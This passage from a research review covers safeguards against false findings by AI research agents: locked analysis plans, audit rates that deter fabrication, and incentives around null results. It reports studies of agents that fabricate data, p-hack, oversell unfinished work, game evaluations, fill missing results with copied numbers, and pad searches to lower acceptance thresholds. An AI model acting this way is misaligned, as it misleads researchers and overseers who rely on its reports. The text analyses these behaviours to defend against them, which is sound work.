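| Significance filter | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

CONFIRM was far better than the simple significance filter at rejecting the flawed claims. On claims from the literature, its strictest standard did about as well as the filter, but 46 claims are too few for a precise comparison.

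Most of CONFIRM's advantage comes from the confound gate. Claims from studies whose patients and controls came from different sites made up 74% to 98% of the flawed claims that each rival accepted. The language-model reviewers accepted them even though the evidence they were given included the link between site and diagnosis. Without the confound gate, the Full standard accepted 24% of the flawed claims, about as many as the NeuroClaw panel. Removing the replication gate raised acceptance of unsupported claims by 26 percentage points. Removing the multiplicity or stability gate alone changed nothing, because other gates caught the same claims. The perfect score is less surprising given that Wei and colleagues built the flaws to violate the requirements that the gates check.

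The experiment doesn't separate the effect of locking the plan from the effect of the gates. Every method judged results from the same locked plans, and the rivals still accepted 23% to 38% of the flawed claims. Locking can't repair a plan that omits an adjustment for the scanning site. But no agent was free to revise its plan after seeing the results, so we can't tell how many more false findings that freedom would have produced. Measuring the two effects separately would take four groups of agents, with both the lock and the gates, only the lock, only the gates, or neither. The lock and the gates also depend on each other, because an agent that could lower the replication threshold after seeing the results could get nearly any claim through the gates.

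CONFIRM can also audit another agent's finished work if that agent fixed and timestamped its plan before seeing the results. When Wei and colleagues required the NeuroClaw panel's claims to pass the Full standard as well, the share of flawed claims accepted fell from 23% to 0%. The audit didn't remove any of the supported claims the panel had accepted.

### How many true findings the checks miss

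On a larger set of 51 supported claims, which includes patterns across many brain regions, the Full standard withheld 59%. Of the withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset, and 73% failed the multiplicity gate. Wei and colleagues conclude that these published effects don't hold in the data they used. Some may still be real, because if two datasets each give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, it will be significant in both only 64% of the time.

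Researchers can miss fewer supported claims by using the Screen standard, which accepted 55% of them in this set, compared with 41% for Full. But on the single-measure claims, Screen also accepted three times as many unsupported claims as Full did. Wei and colleagues recommend Screen for exploration. When they tightened the power requirement, so that a design had to be able to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.3, Full accepted only 14% of the supported claims and none of the unsupported ones.

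They also let the system write and run 289 plans of its own. The Full standard confirmed 74 claims and withheld 215. When they repeated the analyses on data reserved for retesting, 16 of the 65 confirmed claims they could retest (25%) passed all five gates again, compared with 3% of the withheld ones. The 25% understates how reliable the confirmed claims are, because another 22 failed only the power gate, so 58% passed the other four gates.

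A strict threshold can also lead people to discard a useful result. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes AI-assisted research on navigation for four-legged robots. One idea improved the robot's score by 2.6 points, but the plan required at least 3, so the record lists it as falsified. That is honest reporting, and it shows that agents can keep to a threshold despite a tempting gain. But someone who reads only the verdict would discard a method that may work. Recording the gain and its uncertainty next to the verdict avoids this without moving the threshold.

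Part of the loss of true findings comes from how the correction for false ones works, and better statistics can recover that part. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that search for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as a tendency to write long summaries of famous novels. With existing search methods, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. The researchers then reserved half of the queries for retesting the proposed patterns, using e-values and a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The false share fell to about the target, but true discoveries also fell by 36% on average.

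This procedure requires setting a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If an agent allows for 50 but tests only 20, a single discovery still needs an e-value of 500, rather than the 200 that 20 hypotheses would require. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, corrects only for the hypotheses the agent actually tested. In exchange, the agent sees only roughly how strong the evidence is for each hypothesis, and it must stop testing a hypothesis once the evidence passes a preset level or after a preset number of rounds. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

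### Trying again after a failed claim

Waks and Glocker's study contracts are supposed to let an agent change course within agreed limits, but most of that mechanism doesn't exist yet. Wei and colleagues have built and tested a version of it.

When a claim fails, it stays withheld, and the language model is told which gates the claim failed. The model can then propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. A program rejects any revision that changes the comparison, predicted direction, datasets or thresholds, or drops an adjustment. The model can, for example, add a missing adjustment or study a related brain measure.

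Each analysis the agent tries makes the significance threshold stricter for all of them. If the original plan declared one test, a result needs a p-value of at most 0.05/6, or about 0.008, after five revisions, and 0.05/16, or about 0.003, after 15. The system rechecks earlier successes against the final count, so a revision that passed in the first round with a p-value of 0.005 would fail after 15 revisions. Results that pass the recheck have only exploratory support until they also pass on data not used in the search.

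One claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. CONFIRM withheld it because researchers had processed the scans with four versions of the same software, and the plan didn't adjust for the version, which was linked to the participants' age. The language model proposed three revisions. The program rejected one that restricted the study to people aged 65 or over, because that wasn't a permitted subgroup. The other two adjusted for the software version, passed every gate, and then held up on untouched data, where the original claim failed.

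Wei and colleagues compared this feedback with two alternatives on the 215 withheld claims.

| Feedback to the language model | Calls to the model | Revisions that passed on the search data | Share of those tested that passed on untouched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the claim failed | 765 | 49 | 7% |
| The model's own critique | 1,301 | 54 | 9% |
| Which gates failed, and what to keep | 653 | 70 | 17% |

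An agent can therefore learn from a failure without giving up the plan. Even with the best feedback, 83% of the revisions tested on untouched data failed there, so a developer who relied on the search data alone would report many unsupported claims. In a separate test, the language model revised the 150 flawed claims for up to ten rounds, and none of the 10,716 analyses it ran passed. Only about one in nine withheld claims gained a successful revision, and the procedure doesn't help an agent whose failed experiment suggests an entirely different question, which requires a new plan.

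An agent can also game an acceptance threshold that depends on its own search results. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had language models search for stock-trading strategies, trying about 100 in each run. The system accepted a strategy only if it beat the best score expected from luck alone. This threshold rises with the number of strategies tried and with how widely their scores vary. An agent can therefore lower it by adding mediocre strategies that all score about the same. By Gençay's formula, if an agent has tried 100 strategies and adds another 100 with exactly average scores, the threshold falls by about 23%.

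Gençay proposes two defences, a minimum value for the variation and a bar that can never fall. CONFIRM's correction for single measures doesn't have this weakness. It depends only on the number of tests, so padding always makes it stricter.

Agents reported no discovery in 36 of Gençay's 37 searches with the check, but reported a strategy in all 16 searches without it. None of the selected strategies showed a clear profit on later data, whether or not the search had used the check. The check therefore made agents report fewer discoveries without helping them find better strategies. There may have been few good strategies to find, so the experiment doesn't show how often the check would reject one.

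### Registering an analysis for the next language model

All of these safeguards depend on the agent not having seen the result already, but often it could have. When a language model labels the data, anyone can query it and tune the analysis before registering. Rerunning that analysis would reproduce the result and make it look sound, so Thomas and colleagues proposed registering an analysis for the next model to be released.

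Researchers can experiment freely on current models before they register a study. They then register the prompts, settings, statistical test, treatment of unusable answers, and a rule for which future models count. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, and can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Over the period they studied, the median wait for an eligible model would have been about ten days.

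Nearly three-quarters of the false effects disappeared on the next model, and a researcher who picked the most promising configuration would still have failed at least 60% of the time. In addition to the peer reviews, the study used food diaries, from which models judged which of two days had fewer calories. The protocol didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects the researchers had planted in the diaries.

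The diary result is weaker evidence than it seems. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 cases, although the true rate was about 50%. A fair coin would land heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. If the false effects were pure luck, the next model would have failed to reproduce about 69% of them, close to the observed 73%. Only two of the 44 false effects reached 59%, the level at which a standard one-sided test would be significant. The experiment shows that a small lucky advantage usually disappears when the registered analysis is run on the next model, but it provides less evidence about prompts that strongly bias the answers.

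Waiting for a newer model isn't enough to prevent false findings without committing to a plan first. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect in at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited and then searched the configurations again would often have found one.

A dishonest researcher could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that works. If each has an independent one in four chance of working on the new model, ten registrations give a 94% chance that at least one will. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public. They suggest building the protocol into AI research systems, but it works only when a language model produces the data. It wouldn't work for an agent analysing hospital records,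 because releasing a new model doesn't generate new patient data.

### Secret pilot runs

An agent with access to the data can run the whole experiment privately, discard the failures and register the version that worked. In psychology, Yuki Yamada (2018) warned in *How to Crack Pre-registration* that researchers could game the system, and *Boosting Immunity of the Registered Reports System in Psychology to the Pandemic* gives repeated experiments as an example. An agent can repeat experiments much faster, and the registered plan would look the same as one written before the experiment. Vaccaro points out that publishing the code lets others rerun the final analysis but doesn't show what the researcher tried before it.

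CONFIRM counts the tests in the agent's log, which helps only if the log covers everything the agent did. Replaying the agent, as Gunsilius and colleagues propose, can correct for choices it makes during a recorded run, but not for a person who tried several prompts first. The choice of prompt could greatly affect what the agent reports. When Liu added one sentence about earlier research to the prompt, Sol reported success in 19% of datasets if the sentence was discouraging and 59% if it was encouraging.

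A more reliable approach is to keep the agent from accessing the test data until its plan is frozen. Shin assembled the final test data only after the search for forecasting methods had ended. If the data already exist, Shin recommends keeping them out of the agent's workspace and limiting which files it can open. Shin also recommends turning off its internet access, because it could otherwise download or reconstruct the data.

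Turning off the internet also prevents an agent from reading the literature. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a particle physics benchmark, avoids this by taking only the agent's analysis program offline. The agent has up to seven and a half hours to write the program, with web access and practice data. The evaluators then freeze the program and run it on simulated datasets the agent has never seen. Each dataset has a different hidden true value for the quantity the program must measure, such as a particle's mass, so an agent can't succeed by finding or remembering one answer.

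*Propose, Don't Judge* (2026), which describes a system for finding investment signals, instead scores each signal the agent proposes only on market data that arrive afterwards. The agent can't change how much weight each day's evidence gets or alter the set of possible hypotheses partway through a testing period. The system's statistical guarantees then hold regardless of how the agent chooses its proposals or what it tried in private.

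Hiding a file isn't enough if the hidden data resemble the visible data too closely. In an early version of Liu's experiment, the simulation drew its random changes from a limited pool of historical values, so the same sequences appeared more than once. Some agents built models that detected a repeated sequence and predicted what came next. These models also worked on the withheld months, which contained the same sequences. Liu used freshly generated random numbers for the main experiment.

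A model may also remember data from its training. Liu found that Opus could recall some historical investment returns without using any tools. A log can prove that an agent never opened a file, but not that it didn't know the file's contents. In the hippocampus study, the language model may have been trained on many papers reporting that the region shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, some of them based on the same scans. Locking the plan still prevents the agent from changing the analysis to suit the result, but if the agent could have taken its prediction from the literature, an independent test requires data from new patients.

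## Whether an agent paid regardless of the result still gains by fabricating

An agent rewarded equally for null and positive results has no reason to prefer either, but it can still avoid the work of carrying out its preregistered plan by inventing the data. Whether it gains by fabricating depends on how much work it saves, how often someone checks, and how much it loses if it is caught.

### How often a developer has to audit

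Suppose a developer pays an agent 10 points for a completed study and a bonus of 20 for a positive result. The experiment has a 20% chance of a genuine positive result, and running it costs the agent 4 points. The developer audits a fraction q of studies, and an audit always exposes invented data. An agent caught inventing data loses all its pay and owes a fine of 10 points.

An honest agent can expect

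10 + 0.2 × 20 − 4 = 10.

An agent that skips the experiment and invents a positive result earns 30 if nobody audits it and loses 10 if somebody does, so it can expect

(1 − q) × 30 − q × 10 = 30 − 40q.

The two amounts are equal when q is 0.5, so the developer has to audit half of all studies before fabrication stops paying.

Without the bonus, the honest agent expects 10 − 4 = 6, and the fabricator expects

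(1 − q) × 10 − q × 10 = 10 − 20q.

These are equal when q is 0.2, so auditing a fifth of the studies is enough. The required rate doesn't fall to zero, because an agent that skips the experiment still saves 4 points. In general, the break-even rate is

q = (bonus that an honest agent expects to miss + cost of the experiment) ÷ (pay and fine that a caught agent loses).

With the bonus, the rate is (16 + 4) ÷ 40, and without it, 4 ÷ 20. The table shows how the rate changes with the cost of the experiment.

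| Cost of the experiment | Audit rate needed with the bonus | Audit rate needed without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 60% | 40% |

Dropping the bonus therefore helps most when experiments are cheap. When they are expensive, the saved work is itself a strong reason to fabricate.

Dropping the bonus also changes which lies benefit the agent. Once an agent has run an experiment and got a null result, it no longer gains by reporting a positive one, as it would with the bonus unless the developer audited at least half of the studies. The remaining temptation is to invent the whole experiment. The agent may then prefer to invent a null result, which attracts less suspicion unless the study has a positive control.

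These rates also assume perfect audits. If audits catch only half of the invented studies they examine, the developer has to audit 40% of studies without the bonus and all of them with it. An audit that only reruns the agent's code on the agent's own data would miss invented data.

### What an experiment costs an agent

A scientist who fabricates saves weeks of labour. A trained agent that fabricates avoids anything about running the experiment that would lower its expected reward. For example, a developer may deduct points for each step or for computing time. Limits on steps or time have a similar effect, because a real experiment can easily reach them, while an agent can write an invented table of results in one step. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped each attempt after 40 steps or one hour.

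The risk of not finishing can reduce an honest agent's expected reward as much as the penalty in the example. Suppose the developer deducts nothing for steps or time, but an honest agent finishes only 60% of its studies within the limit and earns nothing for the rest. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as if it had lost 4 points for each experiment. An agent that invents its data always finishes. If attempts with invented data score higher on average, training makes them more common, even if the agent isn't lazy and has no plan to deceive anyone.

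The developer can reduce this pressure by rewarding an honest report that the study is unfinished. If such a report earns 5 points, the honest agent expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points, and the required audit rate falls from 20% to 10%. The reward has to stay well below the full 10 points, because otherwise an agent could give up immediately and earn as much as one that finished.

A larger fine also lowers the required audit rate. With a fine of 70, auditing 5% of studies would be enough in theory. But an agent in training learns from the rewards it receives, and at that rate it rarely receives the fine. Suppose training compares eight attempts at a time, as Goel and colleagues' method does, and four are fabricated. With a 5% audit rate, audits miss all four in 81% of such groups, and training then favours the fabricated attempts. A 20% audit rate reduces this to 41% of groups. The occasional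 large fine makes up for this on average, but the agent may fabricate many times before it receives one. An algorithm that rescales rewards within each group would also shrink the fine.

### What changes when readers' attention is scarce

*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) presents an economic model of a similar problem, with a journal in the developer's place. The journal wants to inform its readers, but each published paper uses up some of their limited attention, so only results surprising enough to change what readers do are worth publishing. The researcher's payoff is the chance of publication minus the cost of the research.

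Research costs cause difficulties even if everyone is honest. Suppose that 30% of a study's possible results would be surprising enough to publish, but the study costs the researcher 40% of what a publication is worth. The researcher won't run it if the journal publishes only the surprising results. The journal must either commit to publishing at least 40% of the possible results, including some that readers don't need, or settle for a cheaper and less accurate study. The journal should favour the cheaper study more when readers' attention is scarcer.

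Jagadeesan and Viviano then let researchers exaggerate their results after seeing them. The journal can't observe the exaggeration, and readers take published results at face value. Exaggerating harms the researcher, for instance by damaging their reputation, and the harm grows in proportion to the size of the exaggeration.

Suppose the journal publishes every effect of at least 5 points, and each point of exaggeration harms a researcher half as much as a publication benefits them. A researcher who finds an effect of 4 then gains on balance by reporting 5. The same is true for anyone with a result between 3 and 5, so reported results cluster at the cutoff.

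The journal can remove this incentive by publishing some results below the cutoff at random. If it publishes an effect of 4 half of the time, a researcher who exaggerates it to 5 raises the chance of publication from half to certainty, which only offsets the drawbacks of exaggerating. But the journal then publishes many unsurprising results. Jagadeesan and Viviano prove that the best rule combines this lottery with a higher cutoff. In this example, the new cutoff would be between 5 and 7 if the research costs nothing. If it is 6, the journal publishes nothing below 4, and the chance of publication rises steadily from 4 until it reaches certainty at 6. Researchers with results between 5 and 6 still exaggerate, but the journal tolerates this because those results are worth publishing anyway and small exaggerations do readers little harm.

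Deciding whether to publish a study from its design alone would stop the exaggeration completely. The *Journal of Development Economics* offers to do this for papers it accepts on the basis of a plan. But in the model this isn't the best rule, because it directs readers to results that wouldn't change any of their decisions. Requiring preregistered experiments is best if they cost researchers little. If they cost a lot, the journal would have to publish so many unsurprising results to attract researchers that it may do better to accept studies whose authors can exaggerate.

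Jagadeesan and Viviano also propose a way to reward researchers without using up attention. The journal publishes only the surprising results, and researchers receive a separate reward for putting the rest in a repository. This reward has to rise with the cost of the study so that researchers are willing to run expensive ones. The analysis of the repository assumes that researchers are honest. If the repository's reward is smaller than the journal's, a researcher who can exaggerate results still has a reason to do so.

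The objection to result-blind publication depends on publication both rewarding researchers and taking up readers' attention. A developer can separate the two by rewarding every well-run study equally, storing all the reports, and showing people only the surprising ones. The theory then gives little reason to reward surprising results more, but it still implies that the reward must be large enough to offset the effort of honest work.

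The model's assumption about exaggeration fits agents less well than human scientists. A scientist who stretches an analysis may find a large distortion harder to defend than a small one. But an agent that invents a dataset can produce an effect of 6 as easily as one of 4.5, so a lottery near the cutoff wouldn't deter it, and the developer would have to rely on audits and fines.

### Changing only the request

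In these calculations, agents and researchers misreport only when they gain from it. But language models also misreport when no reward is offered. In several experiments, researchers kept the data fixed and changed the wording of the request, without offering a reward or training the model further.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises a paper by Asher and colleagues from earlier that year, in which two coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary requests, and when the researchers directly asked for significant results, the agents refused, calling it scientific misconduct. But when the request described a search through alternative analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, they did the search and inflated their estimates. The inflation was greater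 in studies that left more room for different analyses.

The wording of a prompt can also affect whether an agent admits that it can't do a task. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce the results. In 10 of the 221 tasks, essential data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so. In some runs, a confirmatory prompt told the agents to try other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the published ones. Alizadeh and colleagues report that with this prompt, correct answers on the 10 impossible tasks fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. The agents filled the gaps with numbers copied from the published paper.

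However, the agents in those runs had a copy of the paper as well as a different prompt, and a separate test shows the effect of the copy alone.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, the published paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70% | 60% |

Claude Code's accuracy had already fallen when it received the paper, and the prompt didn't lower it further. Only Codex's drop, from 27 to 18 correct answers in 30 attempts, can be due to the prompt's wording. The estimate of that drop is imprecise because there were only ten tasks.

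On the full set of tasks, the confirmatory prompt also made Codex more persistent. With the paper but no such prompt, it failed to produce an answer 12.2% of the time. The prompt cut that rate to 0.5% and raised overall accuracy from 65% to 74%. Pressure to finish can thus lead an agent both to solve problems it would otherwise abandon and to invent answers to problems it can't solve. A reward given only for finished studies could have the same effects.

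### Different conclusions from the same estimates

An agent can also misreport a finding without changing any numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked agents to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each agent did this 20 times under each set of instructions. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 runs. When told to select the results that best matched the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18. Yet the average share of its estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's conclusions changed less, from 3 runs in support to 5.

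Telling the agents that they were social scientists who believed in the hypothesis had no clear effect on their estimates or conclusions. Instructing them to select results had a much larger effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the confirmatory instructions, 12 of its 20 plans didn't say what would count as support, compared with 9 under neutral ones. That difference is too small to explain why the number of runs ending in support rose from 2 to 18. At least 6 of the 8 confirmatory runs that did have a rule must have ended in support. In one, the test the plan called for gave a non-significant result, so the agent set it aside and used a looser rule that counted how many estimates were in the predicted direction. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under neutral instructions. Writing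 down a rule therefore isn't enough if the agent can ignore it when drawing its conclusion, but a program could apply the rule instead.

Balani and Panda's own experiment, published in September 2026, shows that pressure can also produce false doubt. They gave a language model a fixed summary of statistical results and asked what the data showed. The experiment combined four kinds of result with four requests: a neutral one, one for complete honesty, one for the strongest possible positive case, and one for brutal criticism. Each combination produced 30 responses. A second language model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each response drew the wrong conclusion.

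| Result in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Positive case | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect explained by another factor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null result from a study with enough data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Null result from a study with too little data | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When the researchers asked for brutal criticism, the model dismissed a real effect in 29 of 30 responses, citing problems such as the sample size. In the responses behind the 100% figure, the model mostly refused to claim a positive effect, but declared a credible null result when the study was too small to support one. Across all 480 responses, the judge found only five that made a result look more positive than it was.

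When another factor explained the effect, the model never drew the wrong conclusion under any of the four requests. The summary stated that the effect had failed a check for that factor. An explicit failed check may protect a report against pressure. A passed check doesn't give the same protection, since the summary of the real effect also stated that it had survived the check.

The model could only interpret the numbers it received. An agent that can run its own analyses has more ways to satisfy a request for a positive case, as Asher and colleagues' experiment shows. But a developer who asks for harsh criticism to prevent false positives could get false null results instead, and these would earn the full reward under a result-blind scheme.

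### Habits from earlier training

Incentives could still be the cause of wording's large effect, because a model's response to wording comes partly from earlier rewards. Balani and Panda cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that AI assistants change their stated answers to match a user's beliefs. The study traced part of this habit to training on human preferences, since people sometimes prefer agreement to a correct answer. A result-blind reward for research removes one new reason to misreport, but the model may still keep the habit from its earlier training.

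Models may also learn a preference for positive findings from the papers in their training data. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles published between 2010 and 2024. Of those that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts, while over 90% highlighted significant results.

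In *Dead Science Walking* (2026), Chauhan argues that AI research systems could make this distortion worse because they retrieve published papers, generate hypotheses from them, and evaluate the results with models trained on the same literature. Chauhan estimates the "null result gap", a measure of how far the literature under-represents null findings, at 0.60 in drug discovery, 0.56 in psychology and 0.35 in cancer biology. By a rough calculation that isn't based on measurements of agents' behavior, the three steps could together amplify the distortion by a factor of 2.18. Chauhan proposes training models on databases of null results. A registry like the one Bisht and colleagues want could supply them.

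Some evidence suggests that models expect too many positive results. In Ning and colleagues' controlled experiments, almost every directional prediction was for an improvement. But a model that expects a positive result won't necessarily report one that didn't happen. With neutral instructions, Claude Code and Codex found support for the immigration hypothesis in 10% and 15% of runs, close to the 11% of human teams that found support in the same data. If the agents had inherited a strong preference for positive findings, they should have reported support more often. The comparison is a weak test, though, because the original study had found no effect, and the agents could have read about it online.

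Agents sometimes misreport their work without being pushed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8% of real coding sessions. The problem may be worse in research. Huang, Xu and colleagues found that agents gamed evaluations unprompted in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% of attempts at narrow ones.

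A news story on Library Learning Space reports that the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues found two research systems, Agent Laboratory and a version of The AI Scientist, making up data and p-hacking. The AI Scientist keeps the best branch at each stage of its experiments, and this selection rule may explain some of its p-hacking. But the invented data could also have come from habits the underlying model already had. A developer could separate these causes by training copies of one model with and without a bonus for positive results, giving both the same neutral request, and counting how often each invents data.

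## How to avoid paying for cheap null results

An agent that earns the same reward for null and positive results can exploit this without fabricating anything. It can run an experiment that is too small or too badly built to detect an effect, truthfully report that it found none, and collect the full reward. Small experiments use little compute, and leaving a broken one unfixed saves the work of debugging, so a flat reward for honest null results encourages bad experiments.

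### What a null result is worth

Suppose an agent tests whether a treatment raises some measure by 0.3 standard deviations, the difference that CONFIRM's power gate requires a design to be able to detect. It compares equal groups with and without the treatment at the 5% level. A reader thinks beforehand that the effect is as likely to exist as not. A null result has a 95% chance of occurring if there is no effect, so afterwards the reader's belief in the effect should be

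(1 − power) ÷ [(1 − power) + 0.95].

With 20 cases per group, the power is about 15%, and a null result lowers the belief only to 0.85 ÷ 1.80, or 47%. With 175 per group, the power is about 80%, and a null result lowers the belief to 0.20 ÷ 1.15, or 17%.

| Cases per group | Power | Chance of a null result | Belief in the effect after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 90% | 47% |
| 175 | 80% | 58% | 17% |
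| 235 | 90% | 53% | 10% |
| Any number, but the treatment never reached the cases | 5% | 95% | 50% |

The 350 cases in the second study are enough for eight studies the size of the first. Under flat pay, an agent that split them up this way would earn eight times as much and leave readers almost as uncertain about eight hypotheses as before. Even if all eight studies tested the same hypothesis, a reader who knew only that all eight results were null should still give the effect a 29% chance of being real.

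A developer could instead reward the agent for how much a study is expected to improve a reader's forecast. A reader whose forecast is 50% has a Brier penalty of 0.25, which is expected to fall to 0.243 after the small study and 0.106 after the large one. The large study therefore reduces the expected penalty about 20 times as much as the small one, with less than nine times as many cases, so the agent would no longer gain by splitting the large study into small ones. The reward is also result-blind, because the developer can calculate it from the plan.

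The Center for Open Science answers the worry that Registered Reports will become a "dumping ground" for negative findings by requiring at least 90% power for every hypothesis test. A program can enforce this for an agent by recalculating the power from the planned number of cases, the effect size and the variation in earlier data.

The agent can get around either rule by claiming to look for a bigger effect. If it says it expects 0.8 standard deviations, 26 cases per group give it 80% power on paper. It can also understate the variation by citing a pilot run that varied unusually little. In machine learning, it might count test images as cases instead of training runs. If it trains one model with each method and tests both on 10,000 images, it can measure the difference between those two models precisely. But another random seed might have reversed the difference, and the agent has only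 one run per method to judge that from.

### The smallest effect that matters

The agent shouldn't choose the size of the effect to test for. Researchers can set a smallest effect size of interest, below which a difference would be too small to matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre scale. Patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a change of about 9 millimetres, so a treatment that achieves less matters little to them. For a new training method, the equivalent might be the smallest gain in accuracy that would persuade an engineer to switch.

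Once this number is fixed, an agent can test whether the effect is smaller. An ordinary null result doesn't show that, whatever the power, because it only means that the data are compatible with no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to do this with two one-sided tests. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.3, one test checks whether the data rule out an effect of 0.3 or more, and the other whether they rule out an effect of −0.3 or less. If the data rule out both, the agent can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

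A study with 20 cases per group cannot pass this test, because its interval extends about half a standard deviation on each side of the estimate, which makes it wider than the distance between the bounds. With 175 cases per group, the interval extends 0.18 standard deviations on each side, and the study passes about 75% of the time if there is truly no effect. Raising that to 80% takes about 190 cases per group, and raising it to 90% takes about 240.

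Some journals also accept a Bayes factor, which measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. *BMC Biology* requires authors who use one to keep collecting data until it favors either hypothesis by a factor of 6, enough to move a 50% belief to 86% or 14%. Authors with limited resources may set a maximum sample size, but only if an inconclusive result at that size would still be important to the field. An agent's developer could adopt the same exception for expensive experiments, though someone other than the agent would have to decide what counts as important.

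An agent can pass an equivalence test with little data if it can widen the bounds. YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy in York, warns that a wider margin in a drug trial raises the risk of declaring an inferior treatment as good as the standard one. *Effects of self-administered binaural beats on meditative and introspective states* derived its bounds from the effect that its smallest group, of 24 people, could reliably detect. This is a recognised way to choose bounds, but it makes them wider when the study is smaller. An agent that used the same method with two groups of 20 would get bounds of about ±0.79. It would then report no meaningful effect about 40% of the time even if the true effect was 0.3.

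A series of such tests can also do damage even when each one is fair. YHEC describes "bio-creep", in which each new treatment is slightly worse than the last but still within the margin, until the standard treatment is no better than a placebo. An agent that compresses a model in five steps could show at each step that accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point, yet lose nearly five points in total. Comparing every version with the original model prevents this.

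### Showing that the experiment could have worked

Neither power calculations nor equivalence tests detect a broken experiment. If the treatment never reached the cases, the two groups are alike, and a study with 175 cases in each group passes the equivalence test about 75% of the time. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its guidance on trial statistics that many flaws in the design or conduct of an equivalence trial push the result towards equivalence. Sloppiness can therefore help a company trying to show that two drugs are equally good, though it usually hurts a company trying to show that a drug works.

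The question in FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is therefore whether the trial could have told an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Investigators can check this by adding a third group that gets a placebo. If the standard drug doesn't beat the placebo, a match between the new drug and the standard one isn't evidence that the new drug works.

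Registered Reports extend this idea with outcome-neutral criteria, which are quality tests that a study must pass for its result to count, whether or not the result supports the hypothesis. Authors name the criteria in their plan. According to the Center for Open Science, journals generally don't accept a plan without them and can reject the finished paper if it fails a critical one. The Society for Research in Child Development first asks reviewers of a finished study whether the data met these criteria.

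Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, insist that authors and reviewers agree on quality criteria before the results are known, and that the criteria not depend on the main outcome. Otherwise an editor who disliked a null result could find a quality problem to justify rejecting it. Any statistical test used as a check must also have enough power, since a weak one would fail good studies at random. When the paper was written, no finished study had been rejected at the three journals where Chambers edits Registered Reports. The criteria may keep careless researchers from applying, or editors may be reluctant to turn down people who have done the work, which would not be a factor if a program checked the work of AI agents.

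The most direct of these tests is a positive control, such as the revealing notes that Ning and colleagues gave their forecaster. The developer has a separate program run the control and compare the estimated effect with the known one. The agent can most easily get around this check by choosing a very large effect. With 20 cases per group, an experiment will detect a difference of two standard deviations almost every time, but that doesn't show whether it could detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The control's effect therefore has to be about as large as the smallest effect of interest.

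An agent could also pass a positive control with an analysis that finds a difference in every comparison. A negative control, which compares two groups that should not differ, exposes this. The two groups must come from separate runs, because an agent that compared a file with a copy of itself would always pass.

Manipulation checks confirm that the treatment took place. In psychology, a researcher might ask participants whether a sad film made them sad. In machine learning, the developer can check whether the new setting changed the training. A "new method enabled" line in the log is poor evidence, since the agent can write it without enabling anything.

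Journals also ask that results be free of floor and ceiling effects. If two classifiers both score 99.5% on a benchmark, there is almost no room for one to score higher, and an agent could choose that benchmark on purpose to get a quick null result. The developer can require the baseline's score to fall within a range set in advance, such as 40% to 90%.

In Research City, Asaria and colleagues pay at approval. A funder that does the same would have to hold back part of the credit until these checks had run, because otherwise none of them could affect pay.

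### A planted effect in a machine learning experiment

Suppose an agent is testing whether a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate. Engineers would switch to it for a gain of one percentage point. Accuracy varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of half a point. The developer could require four groups of 12 training runs each.

| Group | Training | Comparison with group A should show |
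|---|---|---|
| A | Old method | (Reference group) |
| B | New method | Unknown; this is the question |
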